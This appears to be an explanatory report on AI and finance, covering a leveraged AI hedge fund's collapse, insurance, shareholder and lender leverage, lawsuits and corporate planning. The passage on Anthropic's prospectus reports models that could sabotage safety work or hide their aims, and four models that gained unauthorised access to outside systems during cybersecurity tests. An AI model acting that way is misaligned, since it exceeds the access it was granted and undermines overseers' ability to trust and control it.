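Aschenbrenner also expects the price of gold to collapse once AI makes it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, and property to lose value because robots will be able to build anything anywhere. The gold prediction depends on several things going right in a very short time. The property argument is stronger for buildings than for land. Suppose a house sells for 500 and costs 300 to build, so the land is worth 200. If robots cut the building cost to 50 and people will still pay 500 to live there, the land becomes worth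 450. Land loses value only if cheap construction elsewhere makes people less willing to pay for that location.

Some people who expect interest rates to rise borrow at a fixed rate for decades, usually with a mortgage. Unlike a broker, a mortgage lender normally can't demand early repayment when prices fall. But the borrower still has to make the payments from wages that AI might cut.

Options are a cheaper form of insurance when the timing is right. If an option returned 30 times its cost in a transformation, the person in the wage example could spend 2 on options and have 198 either way. But if the options lasted two years and the transformation took ten, they would have to buy options five times, and if they stopped a year too early, they would lose everything they had spent on them.

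Owning shares in several AI companies reduces risk less than it seems to, because chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers all depend on the same spending. Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022, and investors who needed money then couldn't wait for it to recover. A broad index fund includes the big technology companies, along with hundreds that AI might hurt. According to Huxiu, Aschenbrenner thinks more than 400 S&P 500 companies could end up with little value. If he's right, an index fund offers less protection than its large technology holdings suggest.

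### A fund that bet on short timelines

Aschenbrenner launched the fund Situational Awareness in 2024 with about $225 million, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. The fund bought companies that supply the AI boom, bet against software companies and borrowed to increase both positions. By early July 2026 it had $45 billion. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that the fund gained 439% in the first half of the year and had just asked investors for more money when AI shares fell.

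The banks that had lent to the fund then made margin calls, demanding more money to cover their loans. Aschenbrenner had to sell nearly all of the fund's listed shares to the investment firm Citadel, shortly before some of them recovered. The fund lost 67% in July. Its bets against software companies should have limited the damage, but shares like Adobe's rose, so those bets lost money too.

*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) cites reports that the fund used leverage of up to 400%. If that means it held $400 of shares for each $100 of investors' money, investors would lose 80% of their money if prices fell 20%, and all of it if prices fell 25%. Shares in Sandisk, a memory-chip maker the fund favoured, fell 56% in barely a month.

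Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the first nine months of the year. Investors' results depended on when they joined. By the end of September, $100 invested in January had grown to about $189, while $100 invested at the end of June had fallen to $35 and would need to gain 186% to return to $100.

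Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes the fund's latest disclosed positions, from 30 September:

| Holding | Disclosed value or type | Fall in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SharonAI (cloud computing) | More than $440 million | 58% |
| Cleanspark | About $39 million | Not reported |
| IREN | About $21 million | 41% |
| Bitdeer Technologies | About $20 million | Not reported |
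| Fermi | About $11 million | Not reported |
| Nebius (cloud computing) | Call options | 35% (shares) |
| Sandisk, Bloom Energy and a memory-chip fund | Call options | Not reported |

SharonAI made up more than a quarter of the fund's $1.58 billion of disclosed holdings. Its shares fell another 11% in the first half of November. The filing doesn't show whether the fund kept its whole stake, but if it did, it lost about $275 million on the company in six weeks.

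After Anthropic's listing, about 70% of the portfolio was in listed shares and 30% in private companies. Anthropic had been its largest private investment. Aschenbrenner has said he may reduce the stake, though he still liked the company at its listing price.

In a letter to investors on 24 November, Aschenbrenner promised "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). The fund has stopped borrowing money and betting against shares, and is hiring a chief risk officer. It still holds options, which can become worthless but can't trigger a margin call if the fund has paid for them in full.

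Investors can learn little from July's losses about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028, since demand for chips and power was still growing when the fund collapsed. But the losses are strong evidence that an investor can be right about a technology and still lose most of their money, because lenders want repayment long before the forecast comes true. A better test of the forecast will be the frontier laboratories' combined revenue, which Aschenbrenner expects to pass $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, about ten times the rate OpenAI and Anthropic had reached in July 2026.

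### Why no asset insures against extinction

Insurance moves money to the situations where its owner needs it most. Nobody would be alive to spend the money after extinction, so even an asset that rose a thousandfold just beforehand would offer no protection. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance should therefore plan their portfolio around the other 90%. In the wage example, they would still need 18 in AI shares, because the risk of extinction changes neither of the outcomes they are trying to equalise.

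A bet against the stock market might pay off if investors panicked before a disaster, but the winner would have to collect the money and have time to use it. The risk of disaster is a better reason to spend a bit more now, or to give money to people trying to lower that risk, than to make such a bet.

### Saving for the moment when money does most good

A donor who funds AI safety may be able to do more good if AI advances quickly, because dangers would be closer and researchers would need money urgently. Mission hedging means holding assets that would rise in that situation, even if they aren't the best investment otherwise.

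Suppose there is a one-third chance that AI advances fast. AI shares then double, and otherwise they halve, so on average they return the same as cash. If a dollar does three times as much good in the fast case, a donor with 100 can compare the two:

| Holding | Money if AI is fast | Money if AI is slow | Average good done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 100 | 100 | 167 |
| AI shares | 200 | 50 | 233 |

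The shares do 40% more good than cash, even though they earn the same on average. But if a dollar did only half as much good in the fast case as in the slow one, because it was too late to hire and train researchers, the shares would do 67 units of good and cash would do 83. Whether mission hedging helps therefore depends on how well the donor predicts when money will be useful.

How many AI shares a donor should hold also depends on what other donors hold. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of holdings that were worth about $140 billion at the listing price. If AI advances quickly and Anthropic does well, charities could have far more money than they can use. If AI shares crash, many safety groups could lose funding at the same time. A donor who wants to give when others can't might therefore do better to hold fewer AI shares than those other donors. The case for mission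 hedging is strongest for donors whose chosen work would still be short of money in an AI boom.

The donor also has to be able to sell investments quickly. If AI progress speeds up sharply over a few months, the money from a private stake that takes a year to sell could arrive too late. Holding enough cash to cover the next two years of planned grants would at least keep a market crash from shutting down projects the donor already supports.

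### Whether buying shares finances the race

The obvious objection to mission hedging is that it funds the danger it is meant to address. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the largest funder of AI safety non-profits, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. He told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He now wants Anthropic and every other frontier company to slow down. The couple moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025, so that they wouldn't profit personally when it was sold.

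How much an investor adds to a company's resources depends heavily on how they buy. In a funding round, the company receives the money, and an early investor may be one of the few willing to provide it. Someone who buys listed shares pays the previous owner rather than the company. The purchase might still raise the share price a little, which helps the company when it sells new shares or pays staff in stock.

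If each extra dollar of demand raised a company's market value by a dollar, and the company issued new shares equal to 3% of its stock each year, a $1 million purchase of its stock would bring the company an extra $30,000 a year. If other investors responded by selling until the price returned to its old level, the company would gain nothing.

A stock-market listing falls in between. Anthropic received nearly all the money from its share sale, but demand was so strong that if one small buyer had stayed away, another would almost certainly have taken the shares. The buyers as a group did make a difference, though perhaps not immediately. Mowshowitz calculated before the listing that Anthropic still had nearly all of the $141 billion it had raised, so it wasn't short of cash that autumn. It will probably need the money later, given the size of its compute commitments.

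The charge is serious for someone who leads an early round and fairly weak for someone who buys a few listed shares. Conflict of interest is a bigger problem for the small shareholder. A donor who holds AI shares loses money if a campaign for slower development succeeds, and may then find the case for slowing down less convincing. Giving the shares to a charity removes the personal profit, but the charity then has the same conflict. It could limit this by scheduling share sales in advance and keeping the people who manage the shares out of decisions about which campaigns to fund.

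## Using the influence of shareholders, lenders, insurers and courts

Shareholders in AI companies can vote their shares as well as sell them. Lenders can attach conditions to their money, insurers can refuse cover, and courts can award damages or order a company to stop. Investors and lenders have the most power before they hand over their money, while courts usually can't act until someone has been harmed. So far, none of these groups has visibly slowed a frontier AI company.

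### What shareholders asked for

A shareholder resolution usually asks a company to publish a report, and the board can generally ignore it even if it passes. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that the number of AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits in 2026 for the first time. Average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

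| Company | What the resolution asked for | Support | Estimate without insiders' votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft (2025) | A review of how it checks for human rights abuses by customers | Over 26% | No founder control |
| Amazon | A plan to meet its climate goals as AI uses more energy | 18.4% | No founder control |
| Alphabet | A report on its use of outside data to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
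| Meta | The same | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Alphabet | An outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Meta | An assessment of how it uses chatbot conversations for advertising | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet | Formal responsibility for AI risk for the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so a resolution they oppose fails even if every other shareholder supports it. Proposals for equal voting rights failed at both companies, although an estimated 96% of the other votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta supported them. The estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and *Meta AGM Results*, which both assume that insiders voted with the board.

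Founder control is only part of the explanation. All the AI resolutions in the table would have failed even without the insiders' votes, and none asked a company to develop AI more slowly.

Microsoft has no controlling founder, so outside investors have a better chance there. The human rights resolution returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), its backers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as last year's backers held. That is still a tiny part of the company. A similar coalition at Alphabet managed $1.15 trillion in assets, but *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) puts its Alphabet shares at $2.2 billion, or about 0.05% of the company. The coalition's resolution on customers' data got 6% of the vote.

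A shareholder resolution can sometimes influence a company before the vote. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the audit committee proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as the only proposal that influenced the company. That seems to overstate the proposal's effect, since Alphabet set up the committee eight months before the vote and may have had other reasons for doing so.

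Companies can also keep resolutions off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude seven in 2026, and none of them reached a vote. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped reviewing such exclusions that season. In September, it proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leaving the matter to state law and companies' own rules (SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

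### Conditions attached to new money

An investor in a private funding round can refuse to pay until the company accepts a condition. The contract, which a court can enforce, might give the investor regular test results or a veto over certain decisions. Google and Amazon have already made part of their investment in Anthropic conditional on revenue targets and computing capacity, which give the company a reason to move quickly. An investor could instead withhold an instalment until an outside evaluator had full access to the company. A company that needed the money would take this more seriously than an advisory vote.

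*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) similarly recommends that investors, insurers and large customers include safety criteria in the checks they make before signing a contract.

Setting conditions on an investment works best early, when few others will fund the company. Anthropic, by contrast, could easily have replaced a demanding investor in 2026. Investors' special rights also often end when a company goes public, so a condition meant to last should be in the company's charter or in a contract that stays in force afterward.

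### The universal owner

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in roughly 7,200 companies. A fund like this is called a universal owner because it holds a small piece of nearly the whole economy. If one company's recklessness damages the others, the fund bears part of the cost, so in theory it should favour more caution than the company's other shareholders do.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of an AI company and 1% of every other listed company, and the others are worth $150 trillion. A faster AI programme would add $100 billion to the AI company's value, but it would also add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that halves the value of the others. The fund would gain $1 billion but lose an expected $7.5 billion, so it should oppose the programme. The expected loss exceeds the gain whenever the added chance of disaster is above about 0.13 percentage points.

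A universal owner also has little reason to care which company wins the race, because it owns shares in most of the listed competitors. In Gan's model, companies go too fast mainly because they are competing for the prize, so owners who ignored that competition could make a large difference to the companies' speed.

But the fund in the example also shares in the benefits of AI. If the faster programme raised the expected value of all the other companies by more than about 0.4%, the fund would do better by supporting it. Many investors expect a much larger boost to productivity. The fund's accounts also leave out deaths and other harms that don't affect share prices.

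Fund managers may not act in the fund's long-term interests. A manager who charges 0.05% a year earns only $500,000 a year from protecting $1 billion of clients' money, and competing funds that hold the same shares benefit without paying for the work. Managers with larger AI holdings than their rivals would also look worse by comparison if a slowdown in AI development lowered AI share prices this year, even if it prevented harm ten years later.

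Competition law is another obstacle. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in rival coal companies to reduce output. A fund that asked every frontier company to accept the same limit on the pace of AI development could face a similar claim. Asking one company about its safety tests is much less risky.

The votes of Norway's sovereign wealth fund don't fit the theory well. According to voting records from NBIM, its manager, the fund supported resolutions at Alphabet on misinformation and customers' data, but opposed those on AI oversight and training data because it saw no significant gaps. Its guidelines also rule out supporting a proposal that "appears to impose a strategy", which would probably include a demand that a company slow down.

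The fund does sometimes challenge companies. Although it opposed the Microsoft human rights resolution in 2025 (Skjeseth 2025, *Norway*), in 2026 it supported a human rights resolution at Meta and every shareholder proposal at the data company Palantir. ThePrint connects the Palantir votes to growing public scrutiny in Norway, which suggests that citizens may be able to influence a state fund more than the universal-owner argument does.

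Even then, the fund's votes have little effect where founders control the company. It owns 1.2% of Meta's shares but has 0.5% of the votes, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* (2026).

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic gave prospective investors an unusually long list of risks in its October 2026 prospectus. Ortutay counted 93 pages of them in the 335-page document, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus.

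*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model with bad aims could sabotage that work. The company adds that its ability to measure whether models are safe "may decline" as they get better at hiding their aims. According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

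The prospectus also lists caution as a financial risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that extra safety testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Refusing to give the government unrestricted use of its models could do the same. In the court dispute over that refusal, a district judge found that the government had retaliated. Anthropic warns that the dispute may harm its reputation whoever wins, and that customers may delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts.

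Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk too briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti is more concerned about everyday harms, and notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions workers losing skills. Both criticisms are fair, but a prospectus is meant to inform buyers of how they could lose money, so it is a poor place to look for a full account of public harm.

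The prospectus's warnings also protect the company. Under American securities law, buyers can sue over a prospectus that contains a false statement or omits something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A specific warning makes such a suit harder to win. But courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as possible when it has already happened, which is a good reason to disclose incidents like the four break-ins.

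The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus don't commit the company to spending more on safety or delaying a model. They also don't protect it from lawsuits by outsiders, since someone injured by an AI system never agreed to those risks. A victim could cite the warnings as evidence that Anthropic foresaw the harm. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

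### What lenders can demand

A lender can make a borrower promise to keep a certain amount of cash, provide information or avoid some actions. If the borrower breaks the promise, the lender may be able to charge more or demand early repayment.

Lenders have some reason to prefer caution, because they don't earn more if the borrower does unusually well. Suppose a lender provides $100 for a year at 8% interest and loses everything if the borrower fails. With a 1% chance of failure, the lender expects to get back $106.92. If a faster plan raises that chance to 5%, the lender needs about 12.5% interest to expect the same amount. On a $36 billion loan, the size of Anthropic's reported chip deal, the extra interest would be about $1.6 billion a year.

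But lenders care about repayment rather than safety, and a long pause could also stop a company from paying its debts, so they might charge more to lend to a company that was likely to pause. Broadcom's reported guarantee on the chip deal also gives the best-protected lenders less reason to monitor Anthropic.

A safety condition in a loan needs a penalty that the lender would use. Some companies pay a higher interest rate on their loans if they miss environmental targets, and an AI company could do the same if it failed an outside safety audit. An extra half a percentage point on $36 billion would be $180 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Demanding early repayment would be a much harsher penalty, but it might bankrupt the company and lose the lender money too. The lender has the most influence before signing, or when a company short of cash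 needs to replace an old loan.

### Losses that insurers can't pay

Insurers can require safety tests before they sell a policy and charge careful companies less. They have the most influence when a law, a lender or a large customer requires a company to have insurance. But insurance can make a company less careful if the price doesn't depend on how the company behaves.

Some insurers are avoiding the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion gives the developer or its customers more reason to prevent accidents, because they have to pay for them, but it also means no insurer will inspect the risk.

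Ordinary insurance works because losses such as house fires mostly happen separately, so premiums from many owners can pay for the few who have a fire. An AI catastrophe might cause losses everywhere at once. If there were a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe causing $10 trillion in losses, the premium would have to be at least $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The insurer would also need $10 trillion available to pay the claim, while all American property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion of capital.

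AI companies could be partly insured the way American nuclear plants are. Plant operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what happens if the damage is greater. A similar fund for AI would give each company a financial reason to check its rivals' safety. It could cover a serious cyberattack, but not a catastrophe that cost trillions.

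### Lawsuits before and after a disaster

If investors and lenders expect courts to make a company pay for the harm it causes, investors will pay less for its shares and lenders will charge it more interest. A reckless company would then find it harder to raise money even before an accident.

This works for harm that a company can afford. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. But victims of a catastrophe can't collect more than the company is worth. In the earlier example, a $1.5 trillion company gains $100 billion by accepting one more percentage point of catastrophic risk. If the catastrophe did $10 trillion of harm, paying full damages would add $100 billion to the company's expected costs and cancel the gain. Because the company can lose only its $1.5 trillion,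 the extra risk adds just $15 billion.

Courts could partly correct this by awarding large punitive damages after smaller accidents. But the US Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensatory damages.

A court can order a company to stop before anyone gets hurt. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

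The plaintiffs will probably struggle to stop development. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, but the main danger is in the future. A judge would also have to decide which models count as the most advanced and supervise companies that change their models every few weeks. But even an unsuccessful suit could reveal important internal documents if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

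The September antitrust suit already accuses some of the same companies of agreeing to slow down. A clear legal limit would address both complaints.

### Shareholders with a charitable purpose

Even a charitable shareholder can have a financial reason to oppose a company giving up profit. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so every $100 billion added to the company's value adds $26 billion to the foundation's wealth. The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

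Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which is about $16 billion of each founder's $20 billion. If delaying a model reduced the share price by 10%, each founder would lose $400 million personally and the charities would lose $1.6 billion. The pledge reduces the founder's personal loss but doesn't change the total. It could make a generous founder more reluctant to delay, because another billion dollars adds little to one person's comfort but could pay for a lot of medicine or research.

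Wealth tied to the share price therefore weakens a charitable owner's independence, even if its intentions are good. The OpenAI Foundation could reduce the problem by gradually selling shares and buying other investments. Its right to appoint directors comes from special voting rights, so it could sell without giving up control. Anthropic's founders could give their shares away sooner to charities that sell them promptly. The charities' budgets would then not depend on Anthropic's share price, though the founders would still control the general vote.

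The conflict can extend to the groups these charities fund. A safety group that owns no Anthropic shares may still hesitate to criticise the company if its largest donor's money is in Anthropic stock.

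## Preparing a company that buys AI rather than building it

Most companies will deal with superhuman AI as customers. The board of an insurer or a manufacturer can't set the pace of AI development, but it has to make decisions about leases, staff and software that may last ten years. Nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, so the board needs a plan that works for several possible arrival dates. It can describe three futures and estimate how each would change the company's revenues, costs and suppliers. It can then take the steps that make sense in all three, and agree on which events would lead it to take the others.

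### How much companies use AI now

In the latest Census Bureau figures, 25.0% of American workplaces use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using it is above 60%. Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that 53% of employees told Gallup in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

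The figures differ partly because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, explains that this change raised measured use from about 10% to about 18%, so most of the jump in a chart that spans that date comes from the broader question and not from more firms using AI.

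AI has changed how people work much more than it has changed profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people around the world by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 80% said AI made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Managers also overestimated how often AI would lead to job cuts. In 2025, 32% expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

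The time savings from generative AI are small on average and very uneven. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports an estimate that it saved 2.2% of all work hours in May. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours saved. A board could start by finding out what those workers do differently.

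These surveys rely on self-reports and mostly describe models from before autumn 2026. They are good evidence that AI could spread slowly, but weak evidence about what would happen if it could do whole jobs.

### One insurer in three futures

Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums. The table shows its illustrative accounts, in millions of dollars, for today and for one year in each future.

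| | Today | Slow spread | Rapid automation | Severe disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premiums | 1,000 | 1,000 | 880 | 850 |
| Claims | 650 | 640 | 630 | 700 |
| Staff and offices | 200 | 185 | 90 | 180 |
| Brokers' commissions | 90 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| AI and software | 20 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Profit | 40 | 55 | 50 | −160 |

In the rapid automation case, AI handles most claims, and customers' AI agents compare every policy on the market, which pushes prices down 12%. The insurer stays profitable only because its costs fall too. At today's costs, it would lose $80 million a year.

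In the severe case, AI-enabled attacks and accidents raise claims while a recession cuts premiums. The government also suspends the insurer's main AI model, so people have to take over its work again. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that planners focus too much on abundance and extinction, and neglect futures in which frequent AI accidents cancel much of AI's benefit. This is sensible advice for a company, which can do little to prepare for extinction.

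A manufacturer would use different rows, such as orders, materials, energy and machinery. The main danger to it in the rapid case might be a rival whose AI designs a better product.

### Steps to take now and steps to delay

The board can now list possible steps and estimate each one's net gain or loss over five years. The figures are again illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Step | Slow spread | Rapid automation | Severe disruption |
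| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organise claims records so that any model can use them | +4 | +52 | +2 |
| Test a second AI supplier and keep staff who can work without AI | +1 | +15 | +65 |
| Make encryption easy to replace | +1 | +1 | +36 |
| Automate most claims handling now | −15 | +150 | −30 |
| Buy more reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against widespread cyberattacks | −25 | −20 | +125 |

The first three steps pay off in all three futures, so the insurer should start them now. The other two each lose money in two of those futures, so the insurer should set conditions for starting them.

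Suppose waiting for a trigger reduces the gain from automation in the rapid case from $150 million to $120 million but avoids the losses in the other two cases. If the chances of the three futures are 50%, 30% and 20%, automating now is worth $31.5 million on average and waiting is worth $36 million. Automating now becomes the better choice if the chance of rapid automation is above about 39%, rather than the 30% assumed here. Since nobody knows that chance to within ten percentage points, the board shouldn't treat either answer as settled.

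A useful trigger has a number, a date for checking it and a person who must act. The insurer might use these:

- Automate most claims handling when a model matches the best staff on 95% of 500 closed claims, in two quarterly tests in a row.
- Buy the extra reinsurance when an AI-enabled attack anywhere causes more than $1 billion of insured losses. Prices will probably rise after such an attack, so the insurer may want to buy part of the cover sooner.
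- Repeat the whole exercise within a month if a recession begins.

The last trigger is a downturn. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Slow adoption of AI could therefore give way to rapid automation within a few quarters, even without a sudden improvement in the technology.

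The trigger also has to come early enough for the insurer to respond. If it waited until rivals had cut prices by 12%, and then needed 18 months to automate, it would lose about $120 million before it finished. Testing AI on its own claims should give it more warning than watching rivals' prices.

### The case for waiting and the case for moving early

The best argument for waiting is that AI keeps getting cheaper and better. Early buyers also make mistakes that later ones can avoid. Jackson cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies had a mature system for governing AI agents. If early buyers suffer expensive accidents, a more careful company that buys later could overtake them.

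But reorganising a company takes time, however good the models are. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) explains that companies first have to redesign work and train people, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Economists call this common pattern a productivity J-curve. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks companies may now be on the falling part of the curve. If so, the flat 37% doesn't show that the investment has failed. But a failed investment would look the same at this stage, so a board should set a date by which it expects results.

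McKinsey's survey offers some support for reorganising. Six percent of respondents attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and said it had produced significant value. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their companies had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. But the group had only 92 people, and well-run companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI.

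Falling AI prices are a weaker reason to delay a project than they seem, because a company that starts now also benefits from lower prices later. Suppose a project costs $6 million to set up, saves $5 million a year and needs $2 million of AI in its first year. Starting now earns $3 million that year, before the set-up cost. If the company could earn 10% on the $6 million elsewhere, waiting a year makes sense only if the set-up cost falls below $3.6 million. That could happen with custom software, which AI is making much cheaper to write. The cost of retraining staff or agreeing on new procedures with a regulator is less likely to fall that far.

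I would therefore be wrong to treat adoption as one decision.

 A board can start the slow work early, such as organising records and redesigning jobs, and put off long contracts at today's AI prices.

### What stays scarce when intelligence is cheap

If every company can rent the same AI, a company's advantage has to come from something else. A board can test whether each commonly proposed source of advantage holds for its company.

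| Possible advantage | Why it might not last | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer trust | Customers may trust their AI agent's choice instead | Count how many stayed when a rival was 10% cheaper |
| Licences | A newcomer can apply for one or buy a small licensed company | Estimate how long that would take and what it would cost |
| Physical assets | AI may design products that the factory can't make | Price an equally good factory, including the wait for power and permits |
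| Proprietary data | Models may do just as well without it | Run old cases with and without the company's own records |
| Legal responsibility | A richer AI supplier could offer its own guarantee | See whether customers pay more for a guaranteed result |

Trust looks like the most fragile advantage for an insurer that sells standard policies because, as Chatterji and colleagues point out, an AI buyer "would not tire of bargain hunting". Trust should last longer for qualities that customers can't easily judge in advance, such as how an insurer treats people after a fire. Licences and legal responsibility look safer because they depend on law rather than ability, though they protect an insurer only from unlicensed rivals.

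Chatterji and colleagues suggest that internal data could set a company apart when everyone has the same AI. But they ask how long it would take AI to uncover a competitor's valuable secrets. If secrets became impossible to keep, companies would have less reason to avoid outsourcing and might do less in-house.

AI can also lead companies to do more themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their company had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The share was 27% in advanced manufacturing and 19% in insurance, though only 40 people answered for insurance.

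Established companies have more old procedures to change than new ones. Chatterji and colleagues expect newcomers to benefit from designing their work around AI from the start, while large companies may have better access to compute and AI suppliers. Their chapter poses research questions rather than reporting findings. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when it was published.

### Depending on a few AI suppliers

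Chatterji and colleagues warn that if a few companies control transformative AI, they can raise costs and reduce the profit margins of everyone who uses it. In the rapid automation case, the insurer spends $60 million on AI and software and earns $50 million. If that spending doubled, the insurer would lose $10 million. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, so the danger is greatest for companies that need the newest models to keep up with rivals.

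A supplier can also withdraw a model, and the replacement may produce a different decision on the same claim. The insurer could ask for 12 months' notice and rerun its 500 closed claims on the replacement before switching. An open-weight model is a useful fallback because no supplier can withdraw it, though it may be less capable.

The contract should specify who can see the insurer's data, whether the supplier may train on it, and how the insurer can get it back. These terms matter more if the supplier might become a competitor. A company that sells AI for handling claims could later offer the whole service to the insurer's customers. Banning the supplier from training on claims data would help, but the supplier would still learn which tasks customers pay for.

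Governments can also cut off a supplier. After the US government's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, a federal contractor that relied on Claude had good reason to keep an alternative ready.

A second AI supplier gives less protection if both suppliers depend on the same cloud company. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance each year of failing for a month. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared cause, that chance is about 1%, so adding the second supplier only halves the risk of being left without one. The insurer should ask where each supplier runs its models, and practise working for a day without either supplier.

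### Replacing old encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and says there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

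An ordinary company can list where it uses older encryption and ask each software supplier for a date when it will switch. Data that must stay secret longest should come first, because attackers can copy it now and read it later. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and the switch takes three, the old encryption has to hold for 23 years.

The new methods may also fail. In July, Anthropic researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No production systems were at risk, but the result is a good reason to buy software that lets a company change its encryption without rebuilding everything else.

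Better encryption doesn't stop an attacker who gets in through faulty software or a stolen password. In June, intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away. They told boards to make sure their defences work "during a real incident", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. For the insurer, that means restoring its claims system from backups as a drill and timing how long it takes.

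### What buyers can demand

RAND's framework for business, by Cibralic and colleagues, starts with what a company should do itself. Even a small company can put a named executive in charge of AI, list its uses of AI, sort them by risk, and make sure people can override AI in important decisions. Buyers can also use their contracts to ask for safer AI.

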